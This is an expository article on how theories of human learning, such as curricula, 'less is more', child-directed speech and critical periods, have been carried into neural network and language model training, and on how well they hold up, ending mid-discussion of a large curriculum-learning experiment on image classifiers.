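# Theories of Human Learning in the Design of Machine Learning Training

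## Two kinds of learner and the ideas carried between them

In machine learning, a program gets its abilities from data, through a process called training, instead of from rules that a programmer writes. People who design training often borrow from what psychologists and teachers know about human learning. They sort training examples from easy to hard, give a model help and later take it away, or keep it on one skill until it reaches a set standard. Some describe the shaping of a model's behaviour as an upbringing. Each borrowing relies on a transfer claim, the claim that a finding about human learners also holds for a machine learning system, and for the same reason.

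In early 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, compared training large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to teaching from a textbook. "We have to take the LLMs to school," he wrote in a post reproduced on the website Limboy. He matched three types of textbook material to three kinds of training. The exposition, which explains concepts, corresponds to pretraining, the first and largest stage. The worked problems, which show how an expert reaches a solution, correspond to supervised fine-tuning. The practice problems, which usually give the final answer but no solution, correspond to reinforcement learning. Karpathy concluded that models "have to practice," because developers had given them a great deal of the first two types of material and very little of the third.

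The advice held up well as engineering. By December 2025, Karpathy was describing reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the major new stage that developers had added that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). Judging whether the resemblance to school had anything to do with this success requires some knowledge of what happens in each stage.

### Training a language model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", it should assign a high probability to "all" and a low one to "wasn't". Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers in its network that training adjusts. The model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights.

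The method for changing them is gradient descent. The designer first chooses a loss, a number that says how badly the model did. For next-word prediction the loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The program moves each weight a small step the other way:

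new weights = old weights − η × g

Here g is the gradient, the full list of slopes, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step, typically many thousands of times.

Computing g over the whole dataset at every step would take far too much computation, so the program uses a batch, a small sample of the data. Engineers normally shuffle the data first so that each batch is random, which makes its average gradient a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. If the data is sorted by difficulty instead, a batch may contain only easy examples and pull the weights towards whatever suits them. Schools teach material in a deliberate order, but random order is standard for networks, and it is the baseline that curriculum learning (presenting examples in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard) has to beat.

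Pretraining uses general text, mostly from the web. Llama 3.1 405B was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin liken the process to a guessing game named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a text word by word and is told the right word after each wrong guess. In Shannon's original version, from around 1950, players guessed letters. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity.

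Post-training, which covers all the later stages, deals with this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies to tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions. The loss is the same as before, but it counts only the tokens of the response. Preference alignment usually follows, in which developers train the model towards the better of two responses and away from the worse. The last stage in Jurafsky and Martin's account is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that pass the check more probable. In one simple version, the push on an attempt is proportional to R − b, where R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and b is the average of R over all attempts at the same problem. A rare success therefore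 gets a strong push up, and a failure on a problem that the model usually solves gets a strong push down.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a right answer for every token, while a pass-or-fail check gives it at most one bit of information for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long.

### Assumptions about the pupil

Theories of teaching depend on facts about pupils that are so familiar that textbook writers do not need to argue for them. Some of these facts apply to a network in training only after pretraining, and others never apply.

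Working memory, the store in which a person keeps what he or she is currently thinking about, holds only a handful of new items. Cognitive load theory, an influential framework in instructional design, derives much of its advice from that limit, such as splitting up tasks, cutting distracting detail, and showing worked examples before setting problems. A language model can use a context (the text in front of it) of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an autumn 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy compared this context to working memory and the knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read long ago. According to Patel, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights stores about 0.07 bits in them for each token of its pretraining text, while the temporary memory it builds up as it reads a prompt grows by about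 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. So the network's bottleneck is in what its weights retain, not in working memory as a person's is. Advice that rests on small working memory therefore loses its stated justification when applied to language models, though it could still be good advice.

Fatigue has no counterpart in machine learning, since the arithmetic on the millionth batch is the same as on the first. The nearest thing is that engineers usually lower the learning rate on a schedule, so late examples move the weights less than early ones. This can mislead anyone who compares orderings of the training data, because whatever comes last also gets the smallest steps.

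Machine learning training also lacks a counterpart to a pupil's motivation. A pupil has to want to do an exercise, or at least consent to it, and entire theories of education address how to bring this about. Self-determination theory traces motivation to needs for autonomy, competence and good relations with others. A gradient step changes a network's weights without requiring any such willingness. Although a gold star on a pupil's homework is also called a reward, the reward in reinforcement learning is a multiplier in the update rule. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how AI research uses psychology, gives the superficial use of motivation theory as an example of misapplication because it leaves out developmental context and lived experience.

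Prior knowledge is more complicated to compare because a network gains so much of it during pretraining. Teachers build on what the class already knows, and even a newborn animal starts with a lot in place; Karpathy's example is the zebra that runs after its mother minutes after birth. A network starts pretraining with random weights, so its training has no prior knowledge to build on. By the end of pretraining, it has gone through more text than a person could read in a lifetime. By Jurafsky and Martin's figures, young American adults know between 30,000 and 100,000 words, or roughly seven to ten new words a day up to the age of twenty, most of them learned through reading. A theory about building on prior knowledge might therefore hold in fine-tuning and fail in pretraining, so asking whether it "transfers to neural networks" requires naming the stage.

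Human teaching also relies on a shared language. A teacher can tell a child where the subtraction went wrong, and the child can understand and stop making the mistake. Nobody can explain a mistake to a model during early pretraining, because the only correction available is the token it should have predicted. A post-trained model does respond to an explanation in its prompt, often very well. But this in-context learning, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, changes no weights, and what the model learned is gone when the conversation ends. To make the explanation last, developers have to turn it into training data, which gradient descent treats like any other text.

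### From the child machine to the present

The idea of educating a machine is about as old as the field. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be easy to program. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, with the experimenter's judgment taking the place of natural selection. Turing guessed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. Today's models, by contrast, learn from more text than any child encounters.

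Turing recognised that the comparison had limits. The machine would have no legs, so one could not ask it to fill the coal scuttle, and one could not send it to school "without the other children making excessive fun of it". He defined reward and punishment by their effect on later behaviour and noted that these definitions did not presuppose feelings in the machine. He also argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, a symbolic language in which to give the machine orders. Seventy-five years later, Karpathy made the same point when he complained to Patel that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". Turing had tried teaching one child machine himself, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox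 for the experiment to count as a success.

Artificial neural networks began in 1943 as a simplified mathematical model of the brain cell. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt turned the idea into the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples. From about 1965 to the early 1990s most AI researchers worked instead with explicit symbols and rules, which left less for a teacher to do. In the early 1980s some of them denied that studies of human performance had any relevance to AI, while others thought that progress on language depended on such studies. Better training algorithms revived neural networks from 1986, and with them came connectionism, a school of cognitive science that used networks as models of human thought. From then on, ideas passed in both directions between AI and psychology.

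Machine learning still borrows ideas from psychology. Jiang and colleagues trace the attention mechanism, a central component of current language models, to research on how people attend selectively. In *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) find uses for six subfields of psychology, including developmental and behavioural psychology, across the stages of model development. Jurafsky and Martin give less weight to the link with biology, saying that the networks are called "neural" only for historical reasons.

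### Names, inspirations and predictions

A borrowed idea may supply a name for a method, or prompt someone to invent the method, or predict what the method will do.

Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) is the classic attack on flattering names for parts of programs, which he called wishful mnemonics. In the central passage, quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has begged the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He said the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes a companion test, in which a program has stored the fact that happiness is a STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the category G1073 changes the stored fact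 to "happiness is a G1073", which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious".

The renaming test works just as well on training methods. In distillation, engineers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Calling the teacher model A and the student model B doesn't change the procedure, but it removes the suggestion that A knows where B is weak or that B could ask A a question. Similarly, a "curriculum" becomes a dataset sorted by one of its columns. If the case for a method is much less convincing after the renaming, part of the argument depended on the name.

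Mitchell goes further than McDermott and counts "learning" itself among the wishful names, because a person who has learned something can use it in new settings and machines, when she wrote, often could not. Today's models have weakened that example. Her more durable point is that such words can shape how experts think about their own systems, even when those experts regard the words as shorthand. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, reports that Ibrahim and Cheng used an automated measure and found anthropomorphic wording increasingly common in the abstracts of computer-science papers. The overview adds that this wording may narrow the range of approaches researchers consider, which is plausible, though a count of sentences cannot establish it.

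Using a theory of human learning as inspiration is more respectable, and very permissive, because the theory does not have to be true. For the same reason, the success of what it inspires cannot confirm it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Piaget's theory of cognitive development, in which children pass through stages from handling objects to abstract logic, could guide training curricula that run from concrete tasks to abstract ones. If such a curriculum produced a better model, that would not show whether Piaget was right about children, and the model need not have passed through anything like his stages.

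Another suggestion from Jiang and colleagues comes close to a prediction, in that a test could show it to be false. According to the levels-of-processing model of memory, people remember material longer when they process its meaning than when they process only its surface, such as the look of the letters. The researchers think it worth investigating whether something similar holds for language models. One could train two copies of a model on the same facts, one through spelling exercises and the other through exercises on meaning, then train both on something else and measure how much each retains. If both lost the facts at the same rate, that would cast doubt on the claim that the effect transfers to models.

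Only this last use yields evidence, and even then a good result may yield less than it seems to. Suppose a developer orders examples from easy to hard, on the ground that a beginner's working memory overloads, and the model's accuracy goes up. How far this supports the working-memory explanation depends on a ratio:

P(accuracy rises, if the explanation is true) ÷ P(accuracy rises, if it is false)

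If the new ordering also happened to show the model more clean examples, accuracy would probably have risen whether or not the explanation was correct. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the improvement, though real, barely supports the explanation. Experimental controls are meant to move that ratio away from 1.

Karpathy compared training a model to learning from a textbook and later argued against the comparison himself, though the method it was meant to justify prospered. In the post, a textbook's exposition is data on which "your brain is training" as you attend to it. In the interview a few months later, he told Patel that he experiences a book as a set of prompts for his own thinking, not as something to attend to and train on, and that he saw no equivalent in how models read. He was harsher about practice problems. The model makes hundreds of attempts, and the update then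 reinforces every token of the successful ones, including wrong turns. "A human would never do this," he said; a person who has found a solution goes back over which parts went well. He doubted that people use reinforcement learning much for intellectual tasks at all. These are an engineer's intuitions about people, and he cites no experiment for them in the interview. He also called reinforcement learning better than the pure imitation that came before it, which is consistent with his doubts because a checker and an update rule can improve a model whether or not people learn this way.

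### How often researchers borrow, and how carefully

Jiang and colleagues measured how often research on language models cites psychology. They collected 25,843 papers from seven leading venues in machine learning and language processing, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, and kept the 3,962 that mention language models in the title or abstract. Of these, 1,006, or about one in four, cite at least one work that a scholarly database lists under psychology and not under computer science. Together they cite 2,544 such works.

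Theories of education make up a small part of this. The most cited is self-regulated learning, with 70 citations. It describes learners who set goals, monitor their progress and reflect on the outcome, and the survey connects it to systems in which a model criticises and revises its own output. Instructional scaffolding, temporary support that a teacher withdraws as the pupil becomes able, has 55 citations. Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills from recalling facts to analysing and creating, has 35, and researchers use it mainly to design tests for models. For comparison, theories that divide thought into a fast intuitive system and a slow deliberate one have 434.

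The figure of 1,006 overstates the borrowing in some respects. Four of the ten psychology works that language-model papers cite most often are tools for measurement, such as statistics for how far two raters agree, which a researcher can use without borrowing any idea about how minds learn. Another is a review of catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new material alone, so it is largely about networks already. The figure also leaves out authors who appeal to school or childhood without citing anyone, as Karpathy did. The counts for single theories are uncertain too, because the language model GPT-4.1 judged from titles and abstracts which psychology works involved which theory. Any paper that cited such a work was then counted, so the 55 for scaffolding could include papers that only used the word as well as papers that tested a prediction.

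Jiang and colleagues closely read one group of papers to see how well researchers handle the ideas they borrow, and identified four kinds of misuse. The papers were about theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to other people), not education.

The first misuse is overgeneralisation. Some papers treat a test of whether a model can track one person's false belief as equivalent to a test of what one person believes about another person's belief, although psychologists regard the latter as a distinct and harder task. The second is selective citation. Researchers return to a famous 1978 paper on chimpanzees and a 1985 paper on autistic children, when a less famous study of how the ability develops step by step in childhood would often suit their question better. The third is misreading, as when researchers cite brain-imaging work to support claims about social behaviour,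 or present studies of infants' gaze without mentioning that psychologists dispute what the gaze shows. The last is second-hand citation. AI researchers take their account of a psychological finding from other AI papers, so one early misreading can become what the survey calls a "consensus of misreading".

Jiang and colleagues believe that these faults reflect wider problems in how the field uses psychology. They may well be right, since none of the four faults is specific to theory of mind. But the survey gives examples and no rates, and it did not look as closely at the papers that cite scaffolding or self-regulated learning.

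## Starting small and learning from child-like input

Children are worse than adults at most kinds of learning, but a child who moves to a new country usually ends up speaking its language better than the parents do. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn grammar well partly because they can take in and remember so little of what they hear, an idea she called "less is more." Researchers have been testing versions of this idea on neural networks since the early 1990s. They have also tested whether the speech adults address to children is unusually good training material, and whether networks, like people, have an early period in which they must learn certain things.

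### Less is more

Newport started from evidence that the age at which people begin learning a language affects how well they learn it. In 1989 she and Jacqueline Johnson tested the English grammar of 46 Korean and Chinese speakers who had moved to the United States between the ages of 3 and 39. Those who arrived before about age seven scored like native speakers, and scores then declined with age of arrival until puberty. Newport saw a similar pattern among deaf people who had begun learning American Sign Language at different ages. Late learners often used a complex sign as a fixed whole, where native signers would build it from parts.

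She thought that adults make this mistake because their memory is too good. Suppose a new word has three parts and the situation it describes has three aspects. If any combination of parts could express any combination of aspects, an adult who remembers everything has 7 × 7 = 49 possible pairings to consider. A child who caught one part and noticed one aspect has only one pairing to consider. That pairing will often be wrong, but over many words the right pairings recur and the wrong ones don't.

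This argument doesn't depend on anything specific to brains, so if it is right about the learning problem, a network should also benefit from a temporary handicap.

### Elman's network and the failure to repeat it

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist, reported such a benefit in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). He used a simple recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. After each word, the network copies its internal activity into a set of "context units", which feed back into the network along with the next word. This copy is the network's only memory of the sentence so far.

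Elman wrote a small artificial grammar. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number, only some verbs took an object, and nouns could have relative clauses. In a sentence such as "dogs who the boy chases see girls", the network can predict the plural "see" only if it has retained "dogs" after processing the singular "boy". He then trained the network in three ways.

1. He gave it the full language from the start. It failed, even on the sentences it was training on.
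2. He began with 10,000 simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones over five stages, from none to a quarter, a half, three quarters and finally all. The network learned the grammar and could handle new sentences.
3. He gave it the full language from the start but wiped the context units after every third or fourth word. Over the later stages he made the wipes rarer and then stopped them. This worked too, though the first stage had to be longer.

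Elman considered the last version more realistic because adults don't keep relative clauses from children, but children's memory does grow. On his account, a short memory works as a filter because the only patterns the network can find within three or four words are simple ones, such as which words are nouns and which verbs agree with them. Once the weights encode those, the network can learn longer patterns. A network that processes everything at once may settle early on a poor solution that small steps of gradient descent cannot undo.

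The result became a standard citation for curriculum learning, though it is not always cited accurately. Elman's network stayed the same size throughout while the stretch of text it could remember grew, but a passage in *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes him as starting with a small network and enlarging it.

In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried to reproduce the same advantage and could not. They trained simple recurrent networks on languages much like Elman's, either in stages or on everything from the start. They then made the languages more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, so that dogs might bark but not sing. The more of these restrictions they added, the further the staged networks fell behind the others. Limiting the networks'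 memory at the start did not help either.

Differences between the languages are part of the explanation. In Elman's grammar, any noun could go with any verb, apart from number agreement and the verb's own requirements, so a noun did little to help predict a verb that came after a relative clause. In English a noun helps much more, because "the dog that chased the cat" makes "barked" likely. A network learning such a language therefore benefits from carrying information across the clause from the start of training, and withholding complex sentences deprives it of that practice.

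Rohde and Plaut also used a different measure of error from Elman's and much larger random starting weights. They suspected that Elman's settings, especially his very small starting weights, had stopped his network from making progress when it trained on the full language. If so, his staged training compensated for poor settings, and its success is not evidence that a short memory helps with grammar. They also pointed out that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns before long-range ones even when the experimenter does nothing to arrange it, so in that sense the network starts small by itself.

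Both experiments used toy languages with tiny vocabularies. Rohde and Plaut's is stronger because they varied the language and the settings, and starting small showed no advantage in the conditions closest to real speech.

### Language models on a child's budget

Since 2023, a yearly competition called the BabyLM Challenge has provided a much larger test. Its limit on training text comes from estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. The organisers round this up to 100 million for the "Strict" track and allow 10 million in the "Strict-Small" track. Their site, BabyLM (2026), notes that the language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

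The BabyLM organisers provide a corpus, though later rounds let teams substitute their own. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56% of the first version was transcribed or scripted speech and about 40% was meant for children or suitable for them. Film subtitles made up 31%, and speech recorded around children made up only 5%. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

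Curriculum learning was the most popular method in 2023, when 13 of 31 teams (41.9%) tried some form of it. They ordered sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or the probability another model assigned them, and some expanded the vocabulary during training. Most got no consistent improvement. One team, Martinez and colleagues, tested a range of curricula against careful baselines, found no widespread gain from any of them, and won an award for the negative result.

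Warstadt and colleagues credit one curriculum entry with a significant improvement. This was presumably Contextualizer, which won a track with looser rules about data. It kept text from each source together but shuffled the order of the sources on every pass, so the training did not progress from easy to hard. It also recombined chunks of text into new training samples 40 times, which worked better than 40 ordinary passes through the same samples. The recombination seems more likely to explain its success than any resemblance to how children learn.

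The overall winner, ELC-BERT, scored 85% on BLiMP against 75% for the best baseline, largely because of a better network design. It also went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, for a total of over 45 billion words, far more than a child encounters.

GPT-BERT won in 2024. Most language models learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides, and GPT-BERT does both with one network. No entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that hand-designed curricula again brought no consistent improvement.

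The winner, GPT-BERT, had also replaced most of the child-like text. Bazin and colleagues report that it was trained on equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and a synthetic collection called Cosmopedia, so child-directed speech made up about 10% of the training data.

In 2024, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, so the BabyLM organisers capped training for 2025 at roughly ten passes through the data. Curricula were again the most common approach and again did not win. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, attribute the best results to changes in the network or the training objective. On the language tasks in the Strict track, the winning entry scored 58.4, below the 63.0 of the previous year's GPT-BERT, which was retrained as a baseline. The only entry that used images scored 26.7 on the visual tasks,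 compared with 49.7 for the better baseline.

Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser won the language tasks in the Strict-Small track that year, scoring 58.3 against 57.3 for the best baseline. They trained their model to fill in hidden words, and hid the words it was currently predicting poorly more often than those it predicted well. Bazin and colleagues class this as a kind of curriculum run by the model itself, though if it is one, it emphasises difficult material. The training text contained no child-directed speech.

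A new track in 2025 let a larger model act as a caregiver or teacher. The winning team had its student model continue stories, and the teacher scored each attempt for coherence, readability and creativity. The student scored 54.4 on the language tasks, barely above the 54.1 scored by a baseline in which the teacher rewrote the student's text. For 2026 the organisers folded the teacher and image tracks into the main ones. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the tracks had drawn too few entries, that no teacher entry had beaten the models in the Strict track, and that no image entry had beaten the baselines.

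The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, describe the model that stood first in it when they submitted. They raised the average score from the official baseline's 38.9 to 50.2, mostly by editing the text:

| Version of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| As supplied | 39.5 |
| Short utterances joined into 512-word blocks | 45.8 |
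| Blocks also shortened and translated by a language model | 48.5 |

The shortening removed "uh", "you know" and repetitions, so the text sounded much less like speech. Most of the improvement came on tasks that allowed further training. On tests without further training, English and Chinese scores rose by about one point and Dutch scores fell by more than three. The shortening also relied on a model trained on far more language than any child encounters.

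Some recent results do favour curricula, at least in part. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports an entry to the Strict track whose curriculum slightly lowered its accuracy on BLiMP but added 8.5 points on a supplementary test that the organisers built around dialogue and questions. The gain is large, but it is limited to one area and comes from a comparison of two models, so it needs repeating. In The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a participant in the 2024 round also viewed the early results more favourably, judging that some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning. That may be true of particular entries, but across the first three rounds easy-to-hard ordering attracted more teams than any other approach and never produced a clear winner.

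### Child-directed speech as training text

Adults talk to small children in short, repetitive sentences about things in view. In 2021, Huebner and colleagues trained a small model, BabyBERTa, on 5 million words of speech to children. On a grammar test, it came close to a standard model trained on about 6,000 times as many words, perhaps because child-directed speech was better data.

Later, in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), Feng, Goodman and Frank trained some models on 29 million words of child-directed speech and others on the same amount of text from film subtitles, Wikipedia, the BabyLM mixture, or synthetic conversations written to suit children of different ages. The child-directed speech had no special value. Ordering the conversations by the child's age, in reverse or at random made little difference, but shuffling the utterances within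 a conversation did matter. The models evidently used the connection between one remark and the next, but not the gradual rise in difficulty as the child grew.

Padovani and colleagues tested the idea more widely in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025). They trained models on either child-directed speech or Wikipedia in English, French and German, including both models that predict the next word and models that fill in hidden words. On existing tests, the models trained on Wikipedia did better in most cases. But a model can fail these tests because it has rarely seen the words, regardless of how well it knows the grammar. The researchers therefore built a new test that controlled for how often the words occurred in each training corpus, and child-directed speech still gave no advantage in syntax.

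Yang and colleagues (2026), however, got better grammar scores from a child-oriented corpus than from Wikipedia, according to a review by Bazin and colleagues. Child-directed speech made up only 18% to 40% of that corpus, depending on its size, and the rest included other kinds of talk and text. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which presents training data of this type for 45 languages, cites a study that may help explain the conflicting results. The study found that, in German, complex constructions helped models learn syntax and sentence fragments helped them learn words. Speech to children contains many fragments, so training on it could raise or lower an overall score depending on what the test measures.

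Child-level content also limits a model in a way that it does not limit a child. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a collection of educational web text down to what American primary schools teach up to the age of about eleven. They trained models on the remaining 88 billion tokens and trained matched models on unfiltered text. Larger models, further training in mathematics and examples in the prompt all improved performance on primary-school material, but did little for problems beyond that level. The 88 billion tokens are hundreds of times the BabyLM limit, so the study did not test learning from a child's quantity of language. Its results suggest that simple material, in any quantity, will not prepare a model for harder material that is missing from its training.

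### Critical periods

A child born with a cataract may never see well if surgeons remove it too late, even though the eye is then healthy. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in networks that classify small photographs. They blurred the images for the first part of training, then trained on sharp ones for as long as a normal network needs. If the blur lasted beyond roughly the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, the damage was permanent. Error rose from about 6% with no blur to more than 18% when the blur lasted 140 passes.

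Recovery depended on the kind of deficit, and networks that began with upside-down images or shuffled labels recovered almost completely. The critical period still appeared when the researchers kept the learning rate constant, so the usual practice of lowering it late in training cannot be the whole cause. They linked the critical period to the network's own dynamics, in which the outputs come to depend strongly on particular connections early in training and the network later reorganises less readily.

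In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2025), Constantinescu and colleagues trained some models on two languages together and others on one language followed by the other. People generally find a second language harder to learn after childhood, but starting late did not make it harder for the models. People who stop using their first language as adults mostly keep it, whereas the models lost theirs, a case of catastrophic forgetting. To get a more human pattern, the researchers had to add a penalty partway through training for changing the weights that the first language relied on.

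The two results are compatible. Blurring removes fine detail, so during its most flexible phase the network builds features that are useless for sharp images. A model trained on one language, however, can probably reuse much of what it learned when it is trained on a second. "Networks have critical periods" is therefore too broad a lesson, because only some early deficits do lasting harm, and engineers cannot use the analogy with childhood to identify which ones.

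### From models back to children

Many of these researchers want to understand how children learn more than they want to build better models, so a method that fails to raise a score can still be informative. Feng and colleagues, for example, infer from their results that children learn efficiently because of how they learn, not because they have better data.

Bazin and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a model to draw conclusions about children, which need different evidence. The first uses the model as a proof of concept. If a system without some trait learns grammar from the language that a child hears, then the trait is not necessary for learning it. The model doesn't have to resemble a child in other respects, but it does have to succeed, and so far models have succeeded only partly. The best BabyLM model they reviewed scores 86% on BLiMP, where individual people agree with the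 expected answer about 90% of the time. A model trained on 10 million words scores only 65% on constructions that linguists regard as hard to learn from what children hear, and it does little better than chance on forming questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that such models have not refuted the claim that children need inborn knowledge of grammar, and that a failure would not prove the claim either, since some other model might succeed.

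The other argument treats the model as an account of what the child's mind does, so the model has to meet a much higher standard. It has to match human performance under roughly the conditions a child faces, and it should respond to changes in those conditions as children do. Ten passes through a corpus already depart from those conditions, because a child hears each remark once. The organisers reply that people replay experiences in memory, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification offered for equating this with repeated training. They also think it is significant that the share of speech in the training text makes so little difference, since children learn from speech. Either the models learn in another way, or children use something that a transcript leaves out, such as who is talking to them.

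Rohde and Plaut showed that a simple recurrent network can learn an English-like grammar without starting small. This weakens Elman's support for Newport's hypothesis, but it leaves open whether a short memory helps children, because children may not learn the way the network does. Experiments on people provide more direct evidence. In 2001, Alan Kersten and Julie Earles taught adults a miniature language and found that those who started with small pieces learned it better than those who heard whole sentences throughout. But these learners had adult memories, so the experiment did not test whether a child's short memory helps.

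## Ordering examples from easy to hard

The BabyLM teams that tried curricula usually changed other things as well, so it is hard to tell from their scores how much order alone mattered. Other researchers have isolated the effect of order better, first in image classifiers and more recently in language models of more typical size.

### The parts of a curriculum

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, define a curriculum by three choices:

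- The difficulty score gives each training example a number, and a higher number means a harder example.
- The pacing function, g(t), says how many examples are available at step t.
- The order is easy first, hard first (a reverse curriculum) or random.

The training program then works as follows.

1. It computes the score of all N examples.
2. It sorts them in the chosen order.
3. On pass t, it trains on the first g(t) examples in the list and draws its batches from them at random.

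A linear pacing function, for instance, is

g(t) = N × (b + (1 − b) × t / (aT))

until it reaches N. Here T is the length of the training run, b is the share of the data available at the start, and a is the fraction of the run after which everything is available. With 50,000 images, 100 passes, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, training begins on the 10,000 easiest images, has 30,000 by pass 40 and uses all of them from pass 80.

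In this scheme, the easy images stay in the pool as harder ones join it. Pretraining studies often use a stricter version, because a large language model normally trains on its text only once. They sort the whole corpus from easy to hard and train on it in that order, without returning to the easy text.

The difficulty score can come from data about people, such as the age at which they learn a word, or from a model, usually as an already trained network's loss on the example. The difference matters for claims that a theory of human learning transfers to machines, since text that a child finds easy may be hard for a network. In both cases the score is fixed before training starts, so it doesn't reflect what the network learns during training.

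### Reasons to expect a benefit

People most often justify ordering examples from easy to hard by comparing training with school. *Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) contrasts people, who "learn progressively from simple to complex concepts", with language models, which usually get their text in random order. But pupils need easy material first partly because a lesson that is too hard overloads their working memory or makes them give up, and a network has neither problem.

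Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, whose 2009 paper gave curriculum learning its name, offered a mathematical reason why it might help. A network's loss forms a surface over all possible settings of the weights. This surface has many dips, and gradient descent can settle in a poor one. Continuation methods address this by starting from a smoothed surface with only broad valleys, finding a low point, then gradually restoring the detail and following the low point as it moves. Bengio and colleagues suggested that training on easy examples first does something similar. It might, but this isn't guaranteed for any given difficulty score. Leaving out the hard examples changes the surface without necessarily smoothing it, and the new low point may be far from a good solution for the full dataset.

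A third reason concerns the noise in each batch's gradient, which Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, measure with the gradient noise scale:

B = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

G is the true gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the batch gradients around it. If hard examples produce more scattered gradients, an easy-first order keeps B low early in training and delays the noise until later. The supporting mathematics assumes a loss shaped like a single bowl, which a neural network's loss is not. Elgaar and Amiri use the mathematics only to motivate measuring B.

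Neither of the last two arguments involves human learners, so if either is right, a curriculum could work very well and the transfer claim would still be false.

### Twenty-five thousand image classifiers

By 2020, some researchers had found easy-first order better than random order, while others had found hard-first order just as good or better. Wu and colleagues responded to these conflicting results by training more than 25,000 image classifiers.

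The researchers first studied the order in which networks learn images when nobody arranges the data. They trained 142 combinations of network design and training method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they recorded the pass through the training data from which the network always classified it correctly. Networks of similar design learned the images in a similar order. They called this order an implicit curriculum.

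This gives some meaning to calling an image "difficult", at least for a family of networks. It also suggests that sorting may be redundant. When Wu and colleagues trained networks easy-first, the networks learned the images in about the same order as before. Only the hard-first schedule changed it much. (Rohde and Plaut had noticed something similar in recurrent networks.)

For the main experiment, the researchers scored each image by how consistently networks classified it correctly after training without it. They combined six shapes of pacing function with five starting sizes and six speeds to make 180 pacing functions. They ran each function three times each in easy-first, hard-first and random order.

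The random order is a clever control. The pool of images still starts small and grows, unlike in ordinary training, but the images added later are no harder on average than those already there. If easy-first training beats ordinary training but not this control, the growing pool explains the improvement, not the order of difficulty.

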